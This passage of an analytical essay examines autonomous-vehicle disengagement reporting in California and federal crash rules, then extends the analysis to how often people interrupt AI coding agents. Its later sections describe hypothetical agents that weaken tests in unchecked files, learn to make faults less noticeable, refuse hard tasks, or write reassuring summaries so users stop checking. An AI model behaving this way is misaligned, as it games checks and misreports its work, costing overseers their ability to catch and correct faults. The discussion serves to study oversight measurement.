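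Companies also filled in the reports very differently. For *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (2021), Sinha, Chand and colleagues spent more than three months turning the reports for 2014 to 2019 into usable spreadsheets, because some companies had submitted scanned handwriting. In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018), Favarò, Eurich and Nader analysed what triggered disengagements and how far cars drove between them, and found several shortcomings in the regulations. According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), many descriptions were too repetitive and thin for anyone to reconstruct what had happened.

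### The last report

The final set of reports came out in February 2026. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That was about twice the 4.5 million miles of the previous 12 months, which the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) described as a steep fall from over 9 million.

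The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published DMV figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*. Together, the three companies drove about half of the total distance.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

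Zoox's figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 events. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one event per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000 miles.

Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement a year earlier, and Consumer Watchdog took the decline as a sign that Nuro's robotaxi wasn't ready. Consumer Watchdog may have been right, but Sinha and colleagues point out that testing on unfamiliar roads can also raise a company's disengagement rate. They recommended adding details of the test area to the reports. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

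Comparing one company with its own past is not much easier. Waymo's cars drove 1,244 miles per disengagement in the first reporting period and 5,170 in the second. By 2020 the figure was 29,945, as Crowe (2021) reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2025 figure is about a third lower, which could mean that Waymo's software got worse or that the mix of test miles changed. Companies didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which covers cars in ordinary service. Once a company's most reliable cars move into service, its test miles may come mainly from newer software and harder roads.

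The reports also left out simulations, private roads, other states and any system below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. From Level 3, the car can do all the driving in some conditions. The reports therefore excluded Level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises continuously, although most of the takeovers studied on ordinary roads happened at that level. CBT News reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, and only 562 since 2016.

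### Reaction times that start with an alarm

Early reports sometimes included the driver's reaction time, which the DMV defined as the time from when the driver was alerted to a technology failure to when the driver took manual control. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found these times only in the 2015 to 2017 reports and listed three analyses with averages between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds.

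*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) is the earliest of these studies and covers 460,097 miles driven between September 2014 and November 2015. Cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove 92 percent of those miles. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported exact takeover times. After system failures, Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take over across 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds across 487. Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second".

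These averages are less than a third of the simulator average of 2.72 seconds, but neither figure is a lag. Dixit and colleagues note that the DMV's definition of reaction time leaves out the time a driver needs to perceive a problem. The driver on the bend had no alert, so she had no reaction time under this definition.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a second year of data and found an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds. One Volkswagen entry gave a reaction time of nearly four hours, which they suspected was an error. They must have excluded it from the average, because it would have added more than two seconds even across all 5,328 disengagements in their data.

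Both teams found that reaction times rose slightly as a company's cars covered more miles, and both took this as a sign that drivers were becoming more trusting or less alert. The correlations were between 0.11 and 0.19, so accumulated miles explained less than 4 percent of the variation in reaction times. The kinds of failure could also have changed over the same months, which might account for some of the rise.

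### Who ended the autonomous mode

In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the system itself started 48 percent of disengagements on average, but companies differed enormously.

| Company | Started by the system | Started by the driver | Reported as a planned test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Nissan | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Tesla | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Volkswagen | 100% | 0% | 0% |
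| Bosch and GM Cruise | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Volkswagen reported no takeovers initiated by its drivers in 14,946 miles. There may have been none, but it is at least as likely that there were some and the company didn't report them. Bosch and Cruise labelled every disengagement as a planned test. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the companies had planned the tests, but the disengagements during them had occurred naturally.

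Later studies found that people started a larger share of disengagements. *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) found that people started them more often than the system did. When the system started one, the usual cause was a planning error or a hardware or software problem. A study of the 2014 to 2019 reports, summarized in DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, puts the drivers' share above 80 percent. These drivers were uncomfortable with what the car was doing or took over as a precaution.

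A few new companies with different habits could have changed the pooled percentage on their own, even if drivers became no more cautious. A pooled percentage mostly describes the companies that reported the most disengagements. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports that Boggs and colleagues worked with 159,840 disengagements. That is about 30 times as many as Banerjee and colleagues had. Apple and Uber filed so many in 2018 that Sinha and colleagues had to split each company's data into several files.

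The studies also disagree about the trend. In the study DEKRA describes, disengagements started by the system became rarer with experience, while those started by drivers rose slightly. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the probability that the system started a disengagement rose by 0.014 for each month of testing. The researchers who built that model warned that ignoring how much the effects varied from case to case could produce misleading results.

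The stated cause of a disengagement depends on who assigns it. One of Waymo's standard descriptions was "disengage for a recklessly behaving road user", which places the cause outside the car. Banerjee and colleagues sorted descriptions by keyword and classed this one as a machine-learning fault, reasoning that the car had failed to interpret its surroundings. Their finding that machine learning caused 64 percent of disengagements partly depends on such choices.

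### Disengagements and crashes

Banerjee and colleagues counted one accident for every 127 disengagements, and *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an earlier figure of one per 178. These ratios only divide one total by another. They don't give the chance that a disengagement ends in a crash, because most of the early crashes didn't involve a disengagement. Dixit and colleagues list ten crashes from the first reporting period. In eight of them, the car was still in autonomous mode at impact, and in seven it was standing still when another vehicle hit it. The driver had taken over moments before the crash in only two.

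A company that reports few disengagements also looks worse on the ratio of accidents to disengagements. Waymo had one accident for every 18 disengagements and Delphi one for every 572, although Waymo's cars disengaged far less often per mile. Waymo also drove over 50 times as far, which gave other drivers many more chances to run into its cars.

In one crash that followed a takeover, a Waymo car had decided to yield to a pedestrian but hadn't stopped, so the test driver took over as a precaution. A car ahead was also yielding, which left little choice but to brake, and a vehicle changing lanes behind rear-ended the Waymo car. The other driver was legally responsible, but Banerjee and colleagues assign the automated car a significant share of the responsibility because it had left the test driver so little time to undo its decision. A table of disengagements and crashes doesn't record when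 the car should have started to brake, so it can't be used to determine whether the car left the test driver too little time.

Dixit and colleagues found that monthly crashes rose with monthly autonomous miles, with a correlation of 0.73. For Google alone, the correlation was 0.49, just short of the usual threshold for significance. They also report a correlation of 0.98 between total crashes and total miles to date, but this is nearly meaningless because running totals can only go up, so any two tend to be strongly correlated.

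Disengagements started by the car were also correlated with those started by the driver, at 0.73. Dixit and colleagues think that drivers lose trust after the system fails and then take over more often. However, the calculation appears to combine monthly data from Google and Mercedes-Benz, and Mercedes-Benz had hundreds of times as many disengagements per mile as Google. A difference that large would produce a strong correlation even if no driver ever reacted to a failure.

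In the totals that Banerjee and colleagues tabulate, Cruise had about 65 times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo, and about 59 times as many accidents. Busier streets could have raised both of Cruise's figures, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern. The study DEKRA describes found no greater risk of accidents due to disengagements.

### How the definition changes the count

Under section 227.50, a human takeover counted as a disengagement only if safety required it, and the company decided whether it did. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted about the 2023 figures that each company defined disengagement for itself.

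Google took the narrow reading. Dixit and colleagues write that Google told its test drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary, including for comfort. Yet Google reported only 69 manual disengagements for the first period, or one every 6,150 miles. It simulated what would have happened without each takeover and found that 13 of the 69 would have ended in a collision. It classed the other 56 as safety-critical for reasons such as the car failing to yield to a pedestrian.

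Waymo's Arizona data gives an idea of how many takeovers California's narrower definition of a disengagement leaves out. Schwall and colleagues counted every exit from autonomous mode, which they note is broader than California's definition. Their results imply at least one disengagement every 210 miles. In California, Waymo reported about one every 10,000 miles over two years, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). The rate under the broad definition is nearly 50 times the rate under the narrow one. Different roads could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

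If one company reported every takeover and another reported only those that safety required, the first could look 50 times worse with identical cars. A company could also improve its figures by reading the rule more narrowly. The lowest rate any company achieved fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). We can't tell from the reports whether narrower reading or more tolerant drivers contributed to the drop, though better software is the most obvious explanation.

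In 2026 the California DMV described its old rule, section 227.50, in a way that doesn't match the rule's text. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations states that section 227.50 required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A DMV press release two months before the change had described disengagements as cases where the driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern.

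The broad description may reflect what many companies submitted. The DEKRA summary shows that the reports did include precautionary takeovers. But if the DMV's description is taken literally, Google's count of 69 should have been far higher, and Waymo's later figures were too low by a similar factor. Nobody can now correct the old counts, because the reports don't record the takeovers that companies chose to leave out.

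### The rules of April 2026

New California regulations, adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), end disengagement reports. Companies that test with a driver must instead report each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" that led the test driver to take over. The term means a malfunction or deterioration that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

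The DMV's stated reason is that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on system faults, excluding takeovers that came from operational decisions or cautious safety practices. It added the new measure to the testing rules after a first round of public comment, in which "stakeholders" argued that the measure should replace disengagement reports. They objected to the burden of reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV doesn't name these stakeholders in that passage, but manufacturers were the ones who had to file the reports.

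By contrast, a 2024 California bill, *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reports to cars already in service and required companies to file them as soon as they identified an incident. Consumer Watchdog's criticism of Nuro relied on the kind of figure that the new rules abolish.

The table applies each version of the rule to cases like those on the bend.

| Case | Old rule as written | Old rule as the DMV now describes it | New rule |
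|---|---|---|---|
| The steering develops a bias and the driver takes over | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| The driver takes over because she dislikes the car's speed | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Every part works, but the car misjudges another driver and she takes over to avoid a crash | Reported | Reported | Depends on what counts as a malfunction |
| The steering develops a bias, but nobody takes over | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

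Dropping the second case removes a lot of noise. The third case is more troubling, because a car can make a dangerous decision with every sensor and computer in working order. If companies don't regard such decisions as malfunctions, the new reports will omit some of the most important takeovers. The company also still decides whether a failure prompted each takeover, so the narrower count could vary with company policy as the old one did.

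Other new reports rely less on judgement. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) says companies must report hard braking, miles driven, collisions, and driverless cars that become immobilized. Monthly reports began in August 2026 and quarterly ones in September. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres a second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. A computer can check those conditions without knowing why the car braked. But this definition would miss the fault on the bend, where the driver corrected the steering without needing to brake.

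The new rules also cover some cars in service. When a Level 3 system fails and the person in the driver's seat takes over, the manufacturer must report the incident once it finds out. For privately owned cars, the report doesn't have to include the date, time or place.

### The federal 30-second window

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automation, rather than takeovers. The current order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, and the reporting obligation lasts three years from the order's issue. A crash falls under the order if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement.

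Companies have five days to report a crash involving a Level 2 or higher system if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 systems and above only, they must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and include less serious crashes in monthly reports.

Like some of the learning algorithms, NHTSA uses a fixed window, but only to choose which crashes to examine more closely. Without one, a company could leave out any crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact. The window is 30 seconds, or 300 steps in a log with ten steps a second. If the driver on the bend had taken over at step 22 and still left the road at step 40, hitting a tree, the crash would fall within the window because the system had been engaged less than two seconds earlier.

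A 30-second window inevitably includes crashes that have nothing to do with automation. If a driver switches the system off to leave the motorway and hits a parked car 25 seconds later because she wasn't paying attention, the crash falls within the window. Including such crashes does little harm, since crashes are rare enough for people to investigate individually. A window of two or three seconds would be far riskier, because Wang and Zhou found that the danger often kept growing after drivers took over.

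Some crashes that automation contributed to still fall outside the window. Suppose an automated car takes a wrong turn onto a closed road, the driver takes over, and she hits a barrier 40 seconds later while trying to find a way out. This crash falls outside because the window is measured back from the crash to the last moment of automation, regardless of when the fault began.

A takeover that prevents a crash never appears in the federal data, however serious the fault was. California's old reports were meant to cover such takeovers, but its new ones do so only if the company attributes the takeover to a system failure. The federal data is also incomplete for crashes. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, welcomed NHTSA's 2025 decision to keep its crash reporting order but objected that the new version dropped some reports companies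 once had to make and did little about crashes they failed to report.

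## Whether a disengagement rate measures safety or alignment

California has dropped its disengagement reports, but developers still count takeovers, and companies that make software agents have begun to publish similar figures. People usually read a falling rate as a sign of a safer machine. To see when that is right, it helps to rewrite the earlier formula for a count of takeovers as a rate:

D = λ*s* + *p*

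Per 1,000 miles, D is the number of takeovers, λ is the number of faults, and *p* is the number of precautionary takeovers. The share of faults that the supervisor catches is *s*. Disengagements that the car starts would need another term.

Suppose a company tests the same car with the same software for two years, and its test drivers come to trust the car.

| Per 1,000 miles | First year | Second year |
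|---|---|---|
| Faults (λ) | 2 | 2 |
| Share of faults caught (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Precautionary takeovers (*p*) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Disengagement rate (D) | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Missed faults, λ(1 − *s*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The rate fell by 65 percent, although the car was no better, and missed faults quadrupled.

While a supervisor sits in the car, most of the danger from its faults comes from the ones she misses, so it depends on the rate of missed faults, λ(1 − *s*). Once the company removes her, every fault matters, and the danger depends on the full fault rate, λ. The disengagement rate D equals neither, and it can rise even as the drive becomes safer, because a supervisor who starts to watch more closely catches more faults.

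A low disengagement rate limits the fault rate only if we know the minimum share of faults the supervisor catches. Since *p* can't be negative, the fault rate λ can't exceed D/*s*. If she catches at least half of all faults, 1.7 disengagements per 1,000 miles means at most 3.4 faults per 1,000 miles. If she might catch almost none, the disengagement rate sets no upper limit on faults.

### The same driving under two definitions

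A measure with good construct validity shouldn't change much when a different person does the counting. If a company includes a share *q* of its precautionary takeovers in its report, the reported rate is λ*s* + *qp*. In the first year of the example, that rate is 4.8 if the company includes all of them and 1.8 if it includes none.

Some manufacturers leave out manual disengagements that they judge unnecessary, according to Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). This should improve the measure, but outsiders can't tell what value of *q* each company used.

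*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* notes that California never set categories for the causes of disengagements, so each research team created its own, and that before 2018 some companies didn't make clear whether a person or the system had ended autonomous mode. It says people started 25 percent of the disengagements in Boggs and colleagues' sample, but Boggs and colleagues reported that people started more of them than the system did. Either one account is mistaken or the two describe different parts of the data.

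### Harder roads

Even when the definition of a disengagement and the supervisor stay the same, the rate depends on where the car drives. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, followed a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the campus of the University of California, San Diego. The same safety driver made every intervention. The vehicle averaged 414 metres between interventions in the summer of 2019 and 283 metres in the autumn, so interventions per kilometre rose by about 46 percent.

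Paz and colleagues attribute the change to students moving in and starting classes, which filled the routes with traffic and pedestrians. The totals imply roughly 175 interventions in summer and 60 in autumn, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The mix of routes may also have contributed. One route had no marked lanes and was shared with pedestrians and other traffic for 22 percent of its distance, and the other for 58 percent. The driver may also have become more cautious around more people, in which case the busier campus raised both *p* and λ.

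Human crash rates show how much location can matter. In the benchmarks Waymo uses, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company's disengagement rate could triple if it moved its tests from Phoenix to San Francisco, even with no change in the car.

A change in the mix of roads can also hide an improvement. A car might need one takeover per 1,000 miles on quiet roads and ten on busy ones. If it drives 90 percent of its miles on quiet roads, its overall rate is 1.9. The next year, the company cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.8 and 8, but splits the car's miles equally between the two kinds of road. The overall rate rises to 4.4.

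### Supervision that changes as the car improves

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator and that treating it as one is potentially dangerous. Part of their argument is that supervisors sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss faults.

Zhao and colleagues expect these errors to change as the automation improves, because drivers probably become less aware of the traffic and less ready to believe that the car needs them. If so, an analyst could not correct for the errors by subtracting a constant. The driving studies found mixed evidence on trust, but an analyst would still have to measure the effect before correcting for it.

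They add that a supervisor's success depends on which faults she faces, and each update changes the mix, so *s* can fall even if she watches as closely as ever. Suppose a car has one obvious fault per 1,000 miles, which she always catches, and one subtle fault, which she catches half the time. She takes over 1.5 times per 1,000 miles and misses 0.5 faults. The engineers then fix every obvious fault. Takeovers fall by two-thirds, to 0.5, and faults fall by half, but she still misses 0.5 faults per 1,000 miles. The car is better, especially if it will one day drive alone, but measured by missed faults, the supervised drive is no safer.

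This pattern should be common, because engineers learn about faults mainly from takeovers and so tend to fix the ones that supervisors notice.

### Predicting crashes

If the disengagement rate measured safety, it should help to predict crashes, but a higher rate can go with either more crashes or fewer. Among cars with equally good supervisors, the one with more faults should have more takeovers and more crashes. But if different people supervise the same car, the most attentive one should have the most takeovers after faults and the fewest crashes. Data from several companies mix the two effects because both the cars and the supervisors differ.

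The number of disengagements per crash also varies too much to serve as a conversion factor. Banerjee and colleagues found 127 for each accident. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports that Boggs and colleagues' larger collection included only 124 crashes, or one for about every 1,290 disengagements. The ratio was ten times higher because companies that reported huge numbers of minor disengagements had joined the data, not because cars had become ten times better at avoiding a crash after each disengagement.

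*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) still converts a disengagement rate into an accident rate. It equates one Waymo disengagement per 60,000 miles with one "potential accident" per 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes 12.5 to 50 disengagements per accident. Banerjee and colleagues' ratio would give one accident per 7.6 million miles, and the ratio from the larger collection would give one per 77 million. Waymo's driverless cars have had about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. That is within the paper's range, but the range is wide, "potential accident" is vague, and many of those crashes may have been other drivers' fault.

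A better test would compare each company's disengagement rate shortly before it removed its test drivers with its crash rate afterwards. That requires driverless records from many companies, because Waymo's record provides only one data point, however long it becomes.

### Incentives not to intervene

A low disengagement rate is good publicity. When California published its reports for 2016, the blog 4brad ran the headline that Google and Waymo were "so far ahead it's ridiculous". They had driven 97 percent of the autonomous miles and averaged about 5,000 miles per disengagement, ten to a hundred times more than the other companies.

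Automotive World listed rates for 2019 of 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo, 0.082 for Cruise and 38.8 for Lyft. Given the miles driven, Waymo had about 110 disengagements and Cruise about 68, so chance could easily explain the gap between them. Lyft's rate was about 500 times Waymo's, which is too large a difference to be chance, but it could be due to Lyft's software, its roads or what it chose to report.

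A company can lower its disengagement rate by fixing faults, but it takes less work to test on easier roads, report fewer takeovers or discourage test drivers from taking over. Discouraging takeovers is dangerous. On the bend, the average driver takes over about 1.2 seconds before the point of no return. If she hesitates for one more second because each takeover counts against her team, she has about 0.2 seconds left.

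Dixit and colleagues described an early practice at Google in which drivers took over freely and the takeovers were filtered afterwards. That practice avoids this danger but gives all the discretion to the people who do the filtering.

Companies have interests on both sides of the argument. A company with a low disengagement rate benefits from headlines that rank companies by it, and one with a high rate benefits if the public comes to see the measure as meaningless. A company with a long driverless record benefits when attention shifts to crash rates, which a newcomer can't yet produce. These interests don't settle who is right. Zhao and colleagues work at universities, and they reject the rate for reasons that don't depend on which company it favours.

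### Why a falling trend says little about the newest version

Zhao and colleagues still consider forecasts based on disengagement data valuable for planning road tests. In earlier work, they fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports. These models describe how failures become rarer as engineers find and remove bugs. They checked the forecasts against later results and used past errors to correct new predictions.

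They object to using the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. A downward trend over many updates doesn't mean every update was an improvement, and a retrained neural network can get worse at something it used to do well. Safety depends on how the car behaves after the latest change. If that change made it far more dangerous, a model fitted to earlier versions would keep predicting improvement until the next failure came surprisingly early.

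They would accept a trend as one ingredient in a different calculation. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from an engineer's confidence, θ, that the car already meets a strict goal, such as a fatality rate no higher than ε per mile. It then asks how confident she can be, after *n* miles without a fatality, that the rate is below some less demanding limit *b*. Many detailed beliefs are compatible with θ, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence:

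confidence = θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

This assumes that the car's rate is either just within the limit or just above it. Here *b* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for American drivers, and ε is a hundredth of that. The table shows how far the car must drive without a fatality to reach 95 percent confidence.

| Confidence before road testing (θ) | Fatality-free miles needed |
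|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong evidence from design and simulation can therefore save hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A forecast based on disengagements could contribute to θ, but Zhao and colleagues note that someone would first have to remove the unnecessary takeovers from the log and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. They add that the forecasting model would have to be reliable at high confidence, so that predictions made with 99 percent confidence were right about 99 percent of the time. Researchers have rarely checked for this reliability.

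### What the rate can tell an engineer

Inside a single programme, the case for the rate is stronger. If the routes, the drivers and the definition stay the same, *s* and *p* should change little from month to month, and a change in D then reflects a change in λ:

change in D = *s* × change in λ

Suppose the car in the first example improves from 2 faults per 1,000 miles to 1, while *s* stays at 0.9 and *p* at 3. The rate falls from 4.8 to 3.9, which is only 19 percent even though faults have halved, because the number of precautionary takeovers stays the same. The rate still moves in the right direction, and an engineer who knows *s* can recover the drop in faults by dividing the drop in the rate (0.9) by *s* (also 0.9), which gives 1 fault per 1,000 miles.

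*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* uses California records that identify each test vehicle and its monthly mileage, which let an analyst follow one company's fleet over the 24 months from December 2017 to November 2019. Zoox had about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles in that period and fewer than 0.02 in California's last report, a fall by a factor of about 36.

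Better software is a plausible explanation for Zoox's fall, but a stricter definition could in principle produce one as large, since the broad and narrow counts of Waymo's takeovers differed by a factor of nearly 50. The trend is much better evidence for the company than for the public, because Zoox's engineers know whether their definition, routes or drivers changed and outsiders don't.

The recorded causes can be more useful than the rate. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes a tablet app built with Nvidia for test drives. After each disengagement, the co-pilot enters the reason and rates how uncomfortable the car's forward and sideways movements were, so the driver can keep watching the road. Nvidia uses the answers to improve its software's perception, mapping and route planning.

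The co-pilot can also press a button to record an odd manoeuvre when nobody has taken over, which captures some faults that a log of disengagements would miss. A list of 50 such events at one kind of junction is useful to an engineer even if nobody knows what share of all faults it represents. Zhao and colleagues write that many disengagements are near misses, and that studying near misses is a powerful way to find flaws before they cause accidents.

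### Alignment and the faults nobody notices

An aligned system acts as its overseers intend even when nobody would notice if it didn't. Alignment is therefore harder than safety to measure with takeovers, because the faults that matter most for alignment have the lowest *s*.

Suppose a programmer asks a software agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent could repair the program, or it could weaken the tests until the program passes. If the programmer reads every change, she will probably interrupt the agent when it weakens a test. But an agent that weakens tests only in files she doesn't open has the same interruption rate as one that never weakens tests, although only the second agent is doing what she wants.

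Frequent interruptions to correct an agent show that it often fails to do what its users want, at least in the cases they check. Rare interruptions are weaker evidence that the agent is well aligned, because they could also mean that users have stopped checking or that its faults are hard to see.

### How often people interrupt software agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can turn these requests off, a setting Anthropic calls full auto-approve, and can interrupt the agent while it works.

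| User's experience | Sessions with full auto-approve | Turns the user interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% | About 5% |
| Experienced | Over 40% | About 9% |

The auto-approve figures compare users with fewer than 50 sessions to users with about 750. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, but this probably reflects how they supervise it, as Anthropic suggests, rather than how well aligned it is. New users approve each action before it happens, so they can stop a mistake by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The same mistake would therefore count as a refusal for a new user and an interruption for an experienced one. Experienced users may also set harder tasks.

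Comparing users by interruptions per turn or per hour can also give different results, because turns vary widely in length. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If experienced users' turns were on average twice as long as new users', interrupting 9 percent of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per hour than new users' 5 percent. Such a difference in length is likely, because in Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

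Within Anthropic, the trend went the other way. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes real improvement a good explanation for the drop in interventions. But Claude, the model behind the agent, judged which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate isn't fully independent evidence.

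Many interruptions did not follow a fault. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), a group that includes both the agent's errors and things the user forgot to mention. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19 percent clearly didn't follow a fault, because the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Claude also sorted these reasons, and the researchers could not read the sessions to check because of privacy rules.

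The agent also stops on its own to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A well-timed question prevents an interruption, much as a timely takeover request prevents an emergency. Needless questions also prevent interruptions, so an agent that asked about everything would have a very low interruption rate but be of little use.

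Takeover counts have similar problems for web agents. Some users in Guo and colleagues' study rarely stepped in but finished the task themselves when they did. With these users, an agent that failed completely would show one takeover in a long task, while an agent that succeeded after five small corrections would show five.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Permission prompts let a researcher measure *s* directly by planting a fault and seeing whether the user objects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

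Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If an agent proposed such commands at a constant rate, refusals would therefore fall by about 70 percent during a session, even though the agent had not changed.

These figures probably understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the figures, since it was promoting an automated check that replaces most prompts and blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But real users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which is consistent with many of them approving out of habit.

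The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. Plans and commands aren't directly comparable, and most commands are probably harmless, but the gap still suggests that the number of refusals depends heavily on what the software asks people to judge. It also depends on who judges. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscriptions have used the automated check by default, so comparing refusals from before and after that change means comparing two different supervisors.

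### Training a system to lower the rate

Once a developer rewards a system for avoiding takeovers, a lower disengagement rate becomes weaker evidence of improvement. Suppose training lowers the rate for the car in the first example from 4.8 to 3.9. Two very different changes could have caused that drop.

| Per 1,000 miles | Before training | Half as many faults | Faults half as noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|
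| Faults (λ) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Share caught (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Disengagement rate (D) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Missed faults | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The reward is the same in both cases, but missed faults differ by a factor of 11. The learner can end up in the last column without intending to deceive anyone. If a sudden swerve leads to a takeover and a slow drift usually doesn't, training discourages the swerve more strongly. Similarly, an agent whose users interrupt it at an alarming command may learn to reach the same result through several commands that look ordinary.

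Training can also lower the rate by making the system do less, as with the simulated lander that never landed and so avoided being stopped. An agent could lower its number of interruptions per turn by refusing difficult tasks, asking for approval at every step, or writing reassuring summaries that lead users to stop checking.

The remedy is to keep some evidence out of training. A developer could have people inspect a random sample of uninterrupted work and never use the results as a reward. When interruptions fall, the system has probably improved if the inspectors also find fewer faults. If they find just as many, it has probably become harder to supervise.

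### Repairing the measure

Suppose a company has measured a rate of 1.7 takeovers per 1,000 miles. To estimate the number of faults, it needs to know how many of those takeovers followed a fault and what share of faults its supervisors catch. If replays and reviewers attribute 1.2 of the 1.7 to a fault, and supervisors catch 60 out of 100 planted faults, then

λ = 1.2 / 0.6 = 2

and missed faults come to 0.8 per 1,000 miles. These are the true values for the second year of the first example, which the raw rate concealed. With 100 planted faults, chance puts *s* anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.7, so λ lies between about 1.7 and 2.4. With only 20 planted faults, the range for λ would be roughly 1.5 to 3.1.

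A company should replay every takeover, including those it considers routine, because choosing which ones to replay would reintroduce the problem of definition. It should also count errors that wouldn't have led to a collision.

Planted faults give the most direct estimate of *s*, but only for faults like the ones planted. The testers in the coding study faced clearly dangerous commands, and they might have caught even fewer subtle ones. On a public road, researchers can plant faults only when it is safe. In the BMW study, the driver had to be attentive and no vehicles could be close by, which would make *s* look too high. Supervisors who know about the tests may also watch more closely than usual. That is good for safety, but the estimate then holds only while the tests continue.

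Human reviewers can judge whether a takeover was necessary, as long as they don't know that it happened. Someone who has seen the driver grab the wheel will tend to find a reason for it. In a fair test, reviewers would watch clips that end just before a takeover, mixed with clips of uninterrupted driving, and judge whether the car is making a mistake. At least two people should judge each clip. Even with full videos, Wang and Zhou's two sets of labels differed on the purpose of about one takeover in five, and judging necessity from a shortened clip is probably harder.

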